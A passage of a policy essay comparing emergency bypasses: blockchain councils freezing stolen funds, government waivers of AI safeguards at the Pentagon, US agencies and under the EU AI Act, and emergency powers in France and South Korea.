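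The council had no purpose-built power to freeze an account, so it changed a program that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum. This let it send an instruction to move the ether as though the instruction came from the thief's address. The council made the change, moved the ether and restored the original program in a single step.

Most people who replied to the notice approved of the result, but several were uneasy about the method. One pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing in the software limited this to recovering stolen money. Others asked the council to publish the conditions for a freeze, say who may request one, and set a time limit for the vote that follows. The Block quotes Arbitrum's statement that the council acted "with input from law enforcement" on the thief's identity.

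Releasing the ether took much longer than freezing it. In May, token holders backed a plan to use it to repair the damage from the theft, but this was only a preliminary poll, with the formal vote and waiting periods still to come (Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order*). Meanwhile, people who had won old terrorism judgments against North Korea claimed the ether as North Korean property, and a court order of May 1 barred Arbitrum from moving it (The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*). A federal judge in New York later allowed the vote and a transfer to Aave, a lending protocol that the theft had left with large bad debts, but the court's restrictions would still apply to the ether there (Index.vn). Suing for the ether became possible only once it had passed from the thief to a known group that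 courts and creditors could address.

The council used the same method again on October 30, 2026, after the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It froze 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Together they were worth about $31 million at prices a few days later, and again only a vote can release them. On December 1, Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reported that a court in Abu Dhabi had approved a six-week deadline for holders of the stolen funds to hand them over, and listed the foundation that supports Arbitrum among those affected. Arbitrum's full voting process takes at least 42 days, which is also six weeks, so if the deadline covers the frozen funds, token holders would have had to start at once to meet it.

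Two freezes in about six months, each after a very large theft, do not make the power routine. But anyone whose money is stolen on Arbitrum can now cite them as precedent. The council will have to explain why it helps some victims and not others, which would be easier with published criteria.

### What 705 attacks and failures show about speed

Elem and Talmon have collected the broadest evidence on how well these powers work. They compiled 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and divided them by whether an emergency power could have helped:

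| Group | Incidents | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Economic collapses, such as the failure of the exchange FTX | 10 | $61.8 billion |
| Other cases where no emergency power could help, such as swindles by a project's founders | 94 | $7.4 billion |
| Technical attacks where one could have helped | 601 | $9.6 billion |

Someone used an emergency power in 130 of the 601 technical attacks, or about 22 percent. Those 130 cases account for $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion lost, so people intervened mainly in the largest thefts. Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80 percent of the losses from technical attacks. An emergency power is therefore most valuable in a few very large attacks, and a protocol may go for years without needing it.

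Elem and Talmon could verify who intervened, how long the intervention took and how much it saved in 52 cases. They sorted these cases by who held the power to intervene. Key holders are people, often the protocol's own developers, whose digital keys let them act directly. A council is a committee with a defined emergency role.

| Who intervened | Verified cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
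|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote of token holders or the wider community | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The times in the first two rows are medians. They fit the expectation that a few people can act faster than a committee, and a committee faster than thousands of voters. Even 30 minutes is too slow for some thefts. The Beanstalk attacker needed only one transaction, so a pause would have had to come during the one-day wait, before any money had moved.

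The success rates are easily misread as showing that slow votes work best. Each rate is the average of how fully the intervention succeeded in each case, not the share of cases that succeeded. The five votes scored 100, 100, 100, 73 and 66 percent, for an average of 87.8 percent. A sixth case with a score of zero would lower the average to about 73 percent.

The votes also served more to recover stolen money than to stop thefts. In 2025, for example, thieves stole $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The operators of Sui's computers froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from the thieves' addresses. A vote then approved the recovery of the frozen money, with 90.9 percent of the voting stake in favor. Elem and Talmon count this case as a vote, although the operators had already stopped the theft. They acknowledge that the results for such votes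 reflect recovery more than containment.

Their preference for councils as a "sweet spot" between speed and trust therefore rests mostly on nine cases. Those cases may also have been easier, because a council may have time to meet only when an attack unfolds slowly, whereas key holders also have to deal with fast ones. The figures do not separate the effect of the council from that of the attack.

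Elem and Talmon found some support for narrow interventions. Freezing particular accounts or switching off a single feature saved an average of 43.5 percent, compared with 40.4 percent for stopping a whole protocol or network. People also acted slightly faster when they intervened narrowly, with a median time of 90 minutes against 114. The difference in savings is too small to mean much in 52 cases, but it suggests that narrow interventions are no less effective than broad ones.

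Freezing specific addresses can still fail to stop a theft. During the Balancer attack, the company behind the Sonic blockchain froze the suspected thief's addresses within two hours, but 78.5 percent of the funds there were lost. The thief had signed permissions that let a different, unfrozen address move the money.

The numbers are also still changing. A forum summary of the same project, *Legitimate Overrides*, lists 137 interventions instead of 130, with a success rate of 10.9 percent for 2024 and 82.5 percent for 2025. The summary attributes the increase to a more professional industry, but because a few huge thefts dominate the losses, it may be due as much to which thefts happened each year.

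### A formula for choosing an emergency power

Elem and Talmon also offer a formula to help designers decide who should hold the power:

*Expected cost = C + the sum, over every type of attack, of p × (T × D + B)*

- **C** is the standing cost of centralization. Some users will trust a protocol less, and pay less for its tokens, because a few people can override it, even if they never do.
- **p** is the probability of that type of attack.
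- **T** is the time it takes to contain an attack.
- **D** is the damage the attack does per unit of time.
- **B** is the disruption that the intervention itself causes to innocent users.

Suppose a protocol holds $100 million and faces one type of attack, which has a 10 percent chance of happening in a given year. The attack drains $12 million an hour, and stopping it disrupts users at a cost of $1 million. The containment times below come from Elem and Talmon's data, with one week for a vote. The other figures are invented.

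| Who holds the power | Standing cost per year (C) | Hours to contain (T) | Cost if the attack happens (T × D + B) | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | $3 million | 0.5 | $7 million | $3.7 million |
| Council | $1 million | 1.25 | $16 million | $2.6 million |
| Token vote | $0.2 million | 168 | $2,017 million | $201.9 million |

The council is the cheapest choice, at $1 million + 0.1 × ($15 million + $1 million) = $2.6 million. The result for the vote is impossible, because a thief cannot take $2 billion from a protocol that holds $100 million. The formula doesn't limit losses, so a designer has to add a cap. With a cap of $100 million, the vote would cost $10.3 million a year, still the most expensive of the three.

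The ranking of key holders and a council depends on guesses. Key holders would cost less than a council if the chance of an attack were above about 22 percent instead of 10, or if their standing cost were $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Nobody knows how to measure that standing cost precisely. Elem and Talmon estimate it partly from the tone of 271 online posts, each scored by software from −1 to +1. The average was +0.028, close to neutral, though they read it as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions. They say designers should treat such quantities as "structured thinking tools".

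The formula also counts disruption as a single shock, however long it lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that a three-hour pause does not affect three times as many people as a one-hour pause. That is reasonable for a short pause, but less so for a freeze that lasts weeks while a court decides who owns the money. The formula also leaves out some of the ways thefts end. In 2023 a thief took $197 million from Euler, a lending protocol with no quick way to intervene, and Euler recovered money by negotiating.

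The formula also has no separate term for the risk that someone will capture the emergency power itself, as happened at Beanstalk. A designer could include that risk in the standing cost, but estimating it directly would be more useful because it depends so much on what the power allows.

### What each power could do in the wrong hands

Beanstalk's emergency path was an expediting power, and Balancer's pause was a halting power. The table compares the worst that a mistaken or dishonest holder could do with these two powers, Arbitrum's power, and two other narrow designs.

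| Power | Who can use it | Worst result of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk's emergency vote | Anyone with two-thirds of the votes at that instant | Loss of all the money in the protocol |
| Arbitrum's emergency action | 9 of 12 council members | Seizure of any user's funds, or harmful new software for the whole network |
| Balancer's pause | A small group with keys | Trading stops, but users can withdraw |
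| Lido's emergency pause | One designated account | Key functions, including withdrawals, stop for a limited time |
| ENS's veto | 4 of 8 council members | A legitimate proposal fails, and its supporters have to try again |

The Arbitrum freeze had the effect of a halt, but the council carried it out with an expediting power, which lets it install any software at once without a token-holder vote. Token holders have to rely on the council's judgment, the nine-vote requirement and the next election to keep the use of that power narrow. A function that could only freeze an address would give the council less power to misuse. But thieves would know in advance exactly what the council could do, and the function might not help in the next emergency, which could be a software flaw that needs immediate repair.

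Narrower powers can have weaker safeguards. ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, gives its council only the power to cancel malicious proposals. Four of the eight members can approve a veto, because a mistaken one mostly causes a delay. Such a veto could have stopped the Beanstalk theft during the one-day wait if somebody had understood the proposal.

Lido is a protocol that pools users' ether to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum. A vote by its token holders to pause anything may take several days, so Lido lets one account pause certain functions alone, through a single-use mechanism called a GateSeal. The pause lasts for a limited time, and the account has no further power afterward. An unused GateSeal also expires, so the token holders have to replace it in time or end up in Balancer's position.

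A newer Lido design addresses that risk. Each holder of the pause power must regularly send a test transaction to show that they are still active and have a working key. If they miss the deadline, they lose the power and cannot restore it themselves. A holder who keeps responding can keep the power indefinitely, much as a president can keep renewing an emergency, but with each renewal the holder also practices using the power, which only allows a pause.

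## Waivers in government rules for AI

Government rules for AI work only if officials follow them, unlike a timelock, which software enforces automatically. Several of these rules also let officials skip a review or safeguard. The Pentagon can waive its review of autonomous weapons, American civilian agencies can waive safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and European police can sometimes use live facial recognition before a judge approves it.

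### The Pentagon's waiver for "urgent military need"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

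Reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that the weapon will stop or request operator input if it cannot stay within the intended time and area.

Any one of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The official who asks cannot grant the waiver, so one official's claim of urgency is not enough. But a reviewer who expects the other two to object can bypass them by asking for a waiver. The directive does not define "urgent military need". The waiver clause is a single sentence, with no end date, no duty to report and no penalty if the claim turns out to be wrong.

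A waiver removes only the senior officials' review. The directive still requires testing and legal review, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that the weapon has met those requirements.

Many urgent cases need no waiver, because the directive exempts some weapons from senior review. For example, it exempts supervised systems that defend a base by shooting down missiles, where a few seconds may matter. The waiver is therefore mainly for other uses, including attacks on people. A new weapon usually takes months or years to develop, so it is hard to see why development could not wait for a review. The case for a waiver is stronger when a finished weapon is ready in the middle of a war.

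### What is known about reviews and waivers

The advocacy group Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that the waiver was a significant loophole and asked the Pentagon to limit its use and make the reviews transparent. The group cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review." This could mean that no weapon had needed a review, leaving nothing to waive, but it does not quite rule out waivers, because a weapon with a waiver would not have been "required" to undergo review either. When campaigners asked again in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

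No waiver appears to have become public since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon updated the directive, Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, defended it to reporters, saying that it does not ban any particular weapon but "lays out requirements" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

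The military can also avoid the review by classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous, meaning that it attacks only targets an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius attack drone. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators reportedly make the final decision to attack, so the military can treat it as semi-autonomous. The directive forbids commanders from removing that human decision without approval. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is still unclear, however. If an operator sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter, the directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

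Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to disclose more about autonomous weapons. Since fiscal 2024 the Pentagon has had to brief Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on them, and since fiscal 2025 it has had to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves, including any with waivers. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA, also requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver why he issued it, what weapon it covers and how long he expects it to last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

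So Congress learns of a waiver only after it takes effect, and does not have to approve it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) also point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. They recommend an update whenever that happens, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

### The overdue revision of the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by early September, NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

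The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version of the directive by early December, three months after the deadline. In the meantime it has announced other plans, including a military command for drones and robots that it wants running by October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon could have changed the directive without publishing it, but it would have had to brief Congress. On the public evidence, the 2023 waiver is still in force.

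The presidential memorandum that ordered the revision also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against its policy. Agencies can waive this requirement for at most a year and must report each waiver to two White House advisers (Small Wars Journal, 2026). These limits are tighter than those on the exception for autonomous weapons, which has no time limit.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter that June. He doubted it left enough time to study the risks to American troops and warned that an enemy might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" into causing an incident. An ally might then stop letting American forces use its bases or airspace.

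In a January 2026 strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly with AI "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. In November he ordered officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

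Hegseth has a point that delay can kill people too, and a review that nobody times may become slower than necessary. But this reporting rule puts only delays and refusals on record as risks, not approvals that came too quickly. If the Pentagon applied the same rule to autonomous weapons, asking for a waiver would become the safer choice for an official's career.

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. The House's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. The Senate's draft would set much more detailed rules, but Basumallik and colleagues observe that it does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

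### Waivers at civilian agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which covers AI outside national security. It required agencies to apply seven minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment with an independent reviewer, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to bring each high-impact system into compliance or stop using it.

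An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The officer does not have to claim an emergency, but must find either that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The first ground could be used well. The memorandum mentions an automatic safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm and can't practicably wait for a person's approval. The second ground is looser, because most safeguards slow something down and the officer decides how much delay is unacceptable. Agencies also appoint this officer to "champion" their AI goals, so the person who judges the exceptions has a reason to want the system running.

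The memorandum requires much stricter follow-up than the Pentagon's directive. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision, must send the budget office the justification and evidence within 30 days, and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary. But the officer can renew a waiver any number of times, and the waiver provisions do not expressly allow the budget office to cancel one. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system could not use it to challenge the waiver in court.

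### One disclosed waiver and what the count misses

After the April 2026 deadline for AI risk management, the news outlet FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies what they had done to comply. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, identified one waiver in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory. The waiver lets the laboratory skip the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently did not need a waiver.

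FedScoop called the Energy Department "one of the only" agencies with a waiver, so a few others may have had one too. Waivers still covered only a very small share of high-impact systems, since the Department of Veterans Affairs alone was using 90 of them.

Agencies had other ways to avoid the safeguards, however. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at another laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may be correct, because agencies do not usually use an office assistant to decide anyone's rights. Agencies must document such a decision if the use falls into a category presumed to be high-impact under the memorandum. Small pilot projects are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

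Some agencies had neither complied fully nor claimed a waiver. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's one high-impact system in use had not met all the requirements either. Five departments, including Homeland Security, had published no update. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs of their faces. Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards.

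An agency that ignores a requirement avoids the written assessment, report and publication that a waiver would involve. A count of waivers therefore covers only the exceptions that agencies admitted to, and they may have gone without a safeguard much more often. However, the Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew four high-impact systems from use, which suggests that the deadline had some effect.

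Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that some of the government's riskiest tools have no real oversight without these safeguards. He expects more waivers as agencies refine their approach. He doubts that agencies lacked time, because the Biden administration had introduced similar requirements in March 2024.

### Live facial recognition under the EU's AI Act

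The European Union's 2024 AI Act generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places. Article 5 allows it for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A country must first pass its own law allowing such uses, and a judge or an independent authority must normally authorize each one in advance.

When urgency justifies it, police may start without authorization, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. By comparison, American officials have seven days to apply to a court after starting emergency surveillance.

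The Act sets a deadline for requesting a judge's approval but none for the judge's decision. Suppose police switch on the cameras at noon on Monday and apply on Tuesday morning, and the judge refuses on Thursday. Police will have scanned the faces of passersby for three days, unless national law requires a faster decision. Deleting the data would prevent police from using it further, but would not undo any stops and questioning that had already happened. The Act does forbid any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone if it is based solely on the system's output.

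Police must notify two national regulators of each use, and the European Commission publishes annual reports based on national totals. Those totals must include the number of requests judges decided and the results. The Act does not expressly require a separate count of urgent uses, and without one, outsiders cannot calculate what share of uses bypassed prior approval.

According to the preamble to the Act, the exception is justified when getting authorization first is "effectively and objectively impossible", and police should limit such use to the absolute minimum. The European Parliament voted for a complete ban in 2023, but national governments insisted on exceptions. Amnesty International criticized the compromise, arguing that no safeguards can prevent facial recognition from harming human rights. A stricter urgency rule would not satisfy critics who hold that view, because they object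 to the authorized uses too.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 postponement

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must normally show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. High-risk systems include some used for policing, hiring or running critical infrastructure. Article 46 lets a national regulator allow a system's use while it is still being assessed, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The regulator must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, and must inform the Commission and other EU countries, which have 15 days to object.

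In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities may use the system first and ask the regulator for approval during or after its use, "without undue delay". If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. This rule has no 24-hour limit, and a regulator decides instead of a judge. New technology may be crucial to people's health and safety, according to the Act's preamble, so waiting for paperwork can also lead to deaths.

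Article 5's rules on facial recognition have applied since February 2025, but the assessment that Article 46 lets people skip is not yet required. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. Until the duties apply, a police force can use most high-risk systems without this assessment and without claiming an emergency.

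| Exception | Who certifies the need | What ends it | Who learns of it | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon waiver | One of four senior officials asks, and the deputy secretary decides | No set end | Congress, within 30 days | No stated consequence |
| M-25-21 waiver | The agency's chief AI officer | Revocation, or failure to recertify each year | The budget office within 30 days, and the public through a summary | The agency must comply or stop using the system |
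| Article 5, facial recognition | The police at first, then a judge or independent authority | Refusal, or the end of the authorized use | Two regulators, and the public through annual totals | Police stop and delete the data and results |
| Article 46, urgent use | Police or civil protection authorities at first, then a regulator | Refusal, or the end of the authorized period | The regulator, then the Commission and other countries if it approves | They stop and discard the results |

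Only the European exceptions in the table require the claim of urgency to go to someone outside the organization that made it, who can reject it. If the claim is rejected, the user also loses what it gained. That penalty suits facial recognition, because police want the information and can be made to delete it. A similar penalty would be harder to design for a weapon, because the Pentagon could withdraw a weapon whose waiver proved unjustified but could not undo an attack.

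## Why some bypasses became routine and others stayed rare

People who design an emergency bypass usually expect it to be used rarely. Canada's negotiators expected this in 1981, and outside Quebec they were right for more than three decades. Norwegian hospitals called their bypass an exception, but staff used it for 17 percent of record views.

| Bypass | Who certifies the need | What ends the power | Who reviews | Count of uses | Reversible? | How use changed |
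|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies | The president | The president, or Congress with two-thirds if he objects | Congress, seldom; courts, mainly on what the powers allow | Yes, published | Sometimes, as with tariff refunds | 4 in force in 1973, about 50 in 2026 |
| War powers | The president and his lawyers | Repeal or a cut in funding | Congress; courts stay out | Partly, through reports | No | By 2016, presidents had cited the 2001 law for action in 14 countries |
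| Border and power plant waivers | A cabinet secretary | Border: no end date. Plants: 90 days, renewable | Courts, though barely for the border | Yes, published | Rarely | No border waivers in 2009–2016, at least 13 in 2025–2026 |
| Notwithstanding clause | A legislature, with no claim of emergency | Five years, renewable | Voters; courts within narrow limits | Yes, in statutes | The law, but not all its effects | Outside Quebec, 3 laws in 36 years, then 6 in 8 |
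| FBI exigent letters | Whoever signed | A ban in 2007 | Nobody, until the inspector general | No | Partly, by deleting records | 70 in 2003, 323 in 2004, 35 in 2006 |
| Hospital overrides | The clinician | Each use ends by itself | The hospital, mostly by spot checks | Yes, automatic | No | In Australia, 80 in July 2018, about 550 a month in 2022 |
| Blockchain emergency powers | Key holders, a council or voters | An expiry date, a vote or nothing | Token holders | Yes, on a public ledger | A freeze, but seldom a theft | Arbitrum's council froze funds twice in 2026 |
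| Waivers in AI rules | Senior officials, or police in Europe | Varies; no set end at the Pentagon | Congress or the budget office; a judge or regulator in Europe | Partly | Stored data, but not an attack | Too new for a trend |

National emergencies, the Norwegian hospital exceptions and, while they lasted, the FBI's letters all became routine. Freezes by Arbitrum's council are still rare. The notwithstanding clause is especially informative because its use changed while its wording stayed the same. Eight cases are too few to prove a general explanation, and several attracted attention only because something went wrong, but they can show where an explanation falls short.

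### Five explanations

A slow ordinary channel gives people a reason to avoid it, but delay seems to matter most when the same people run into it every day. A nurse may need a locked drug several times in a shift, while a premier may lose an important Charter case once in a term. Delay fits the hospitals, where staff used exceptions for referrals and outpatient visits, and the FBI unit, which could not issue a national security letter itself. The FBI followed the rules better once new software made the proper letters easier to produce. Arbitrum's ordinary channel takes at least 42 days, yet its council has frozen funds only twice. In Canada, amending the constitution was as hard in 1995 as in 2025, so slowness cannot explain why governments began to use the notwithstanding clause more.

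Nearly every bypass in the table has a self-certified trigger, including the rare ones, so the table is a poor test of that explanation. Constitutions vary more, and *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments declare more emergencies when their constitution makes it easier, for example by requiring fewer people to agree. The number of people who must agree also varies among the eight cases. An exigent letter needed one signature, whereas an emergency action on Arbitrum needs nine of 12 council members. The notwithstanding clause requires a vote of the whole legislature, which a premier with a loyal majority can usually win.

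Renewal by default better explains how long powers last than how often people use them. American emergencies accumulate because a president can renew each one by issuing a short notice, and the 2001 war authorization needs no renewal. Hospital overrides and exigent letters became routine even though they had nothing to renew. Overrides under the notwithstanding clause lapse by default, but use of the clause still grew.

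The lack of a count is the weakest explanation. It fits the FBI unit, which did not have to keep copies of its letters. It does not fit the Norwegian hospitals, which logged every exception, or presidents and cabinet secretaries, who publish their declarations and waivers. A count restrains people only if someone has the time to read it and the power to act on it, and the Norwegian hospitals had far more exceptions than they could check. The table may understate the support for this explanation, though, because researchers can rarely study a bypass that leaves no record.

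The explanation that fits the most cases is that a bypass becomes routine when a false claim has no consequence. A president who declares a doubtful emergency risks little more than losing the powers it gave him. FBI agents kept the phone records whether or not they sent the promised subpoena, and Norwegian clinicians could choose any reason from a menu. The explanation also fits Canada, where governments used the notwithstanding clause more once they expected less political damage from it.

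The good cause exception for federal regulations is the main counterexample, since agencies used it often even though courts can strike down the resulting rules. The possibility of a penalty keeps a bypass rare only if the penalty is also likely. RaDonda Vaught was prosecuted after a patient died, but nurses who overrode the medication cabinet without need and harmed nobody had little reason to fear punishment.

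The best reading of the table is that a bypass becomes routine when people often face the delay it avoids and lose nothing by falsely claiming an emergency. Renewal by default then lets old uses continue after the reasons for them have gone.

### France and South Korea

On November 13, 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande's government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law, which let police search homes without a judge's warrant and let officials put people under house arrest. The cabinet can declare such an emergency, but it ends after 12 days unless parliament extends it. American reformers want national emergencies in the United States to end by default too, unless Congress extends them.

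Parliament extended the emergency six times. The first extension passed the National Assembly, the lower house, by 551 votes to 6. On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that he would let the emergency end later that month. That night a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week, the Assembly voted 489 to 26 to extend the emergency for another six months.

The emergency ended on November 1, 2017, after almost two years, but parliament had just put versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could still set up security zones around events, close places of worship, restrict a suspect's movements and, now with a judge's approval, search homes. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021.

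French judges limited the emergency powers without ending the state of emergency. The Constitutional Council, which rules on whether laws are constitutional, upheld house arrest in December 2015. It later struck down powers to copy computer data during searches and to ban people from an area. Officials had used the ban against demonstrators.

A required vote does not guarantee that an emergency will end when the danger fades. Legislators run little risk by voting to extend it, but they may be blamed for the next attack if they vote to end it.

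South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:29 p.m. on December 3, 2024, and the emergency was over in about six hours. The law allows martial law in a war or when serious disorder considerably impedes the work of the state. Yoon instead complained that the opposition had begun 22 impeachment motions against officials and prosecutors, according to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law.

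South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it. After the president declared martial law, soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly building, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members voted to end martial law, and none voted against. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, credits the citizens who rushed to the Assembly, the troops' reluctance, the opposition's speed and support from lawmakers on both sides.

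The legal rule gave these people a definite goal, a majority vote before morning, but it worked only because they could reach the chamber. An analysis in Asia Times points out that if a president could use martial law to shut the Assembly, nobody else would have the power to lift it.

The courts then imposed consequences far heavier than any in the eight cases. The Constitutional Court voted 8–0 in April 2025 to remove Yoon from office, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. Unlike many American judges, the Korean judges held that they could review an emergency declaration even if it was a "high-level political decision" (Korea Pro's unofficial translation).

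Yoon's criminal trials have continued for much longer. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) lists ten cases. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and prosecutors have asked for the death penalty. The Seoul High Court is set to rule on January 26, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

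Yoon's first final conviction, in July 2026, was for violating procedure and resisting arrest. South Korean law requires the Cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law. Yoon called 11 members to his office, where several say he only informed them of his decision, and he left out nine others or told them too late. He also falsified the official proclamation to hide the lapse. The Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). In November it confirmed his first final acquittal, on a charge of lying about his plans for the Cabinet meeting (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*, 2026).

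In another case, an appeals court sentenced Yoon on December 4, 2026, to 23 years in prison, down from 30, for approving drone flights into North Korea. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the court found he meant to provoke an attack and use it as a pretext for martial law. Justice Jackson had warned of something like this in the 1952 steel case.

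The prospect of punishment did not deter Yoon. In 1996 a South Korean court had sentenced a former president, Chun Doo-hwan, to death for seizing power, though his sentence was reduced on appeal and he was later pardoned. The precedent may have influenced the soldiers more, since they had to decide that night whether to carry out Yoon's orders.

Comparing France and South Korea can't isolate the effect of their legal rules, because their circumstances also differed. France had suffered a terrible attack, and its government and parliament agreed about the response. South Korea had suffered no attack, the opposition controlled the Assembly, and martial law was aimed at the Assembly itself.

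### Emergencies and democratic decline

Political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), they found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They used ratings from V-Dem, a research project that asks thousands of experts to assess the health of each country's democracy. In a summary for Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they counted 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down.

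The 75 percent increase is relative, and erosion is uncommon. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, the increase would raise that chance to 3.5 percent. But when a state of emergency coincided with a significant decline, 86 percent of the democracies eventually collapsed.

The estimate also depends on the method. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59 percent for the same number of countries and the same years. That figure already accounted for differences in economic development and inequality.

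Neither figure shows that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already wants to dismantle a democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, used a state of emergency to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. He might have tried to weaken his opponents without the state of emergency, though probably more slowly. A war or wave of terrorism could also cause both an emergency and a decline. The 2019 version therefore compares a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

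*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, tentatively concludes that terrorism does more damage by enlarging the state's security apparatus and corroding politics than through emergency powers. The French case partly supports this, because the powers that lasted there were in ordinary law.

*Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, a dissertation on 147 constitutions, tries to separate cause from effect. It uses a constitution's level of detail to predict how strong a leader's emergency powers are, and assumes that this detail does not affect conflict in any other way. It finds that stronger powers give leaders a reason to provoke international conflict, as the Korean judges found Yoon had tried to do. The assumption is hard to check, because a country that has lived through a war may write a more detailed constitution.

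### Emergency powers and deaths in disasters

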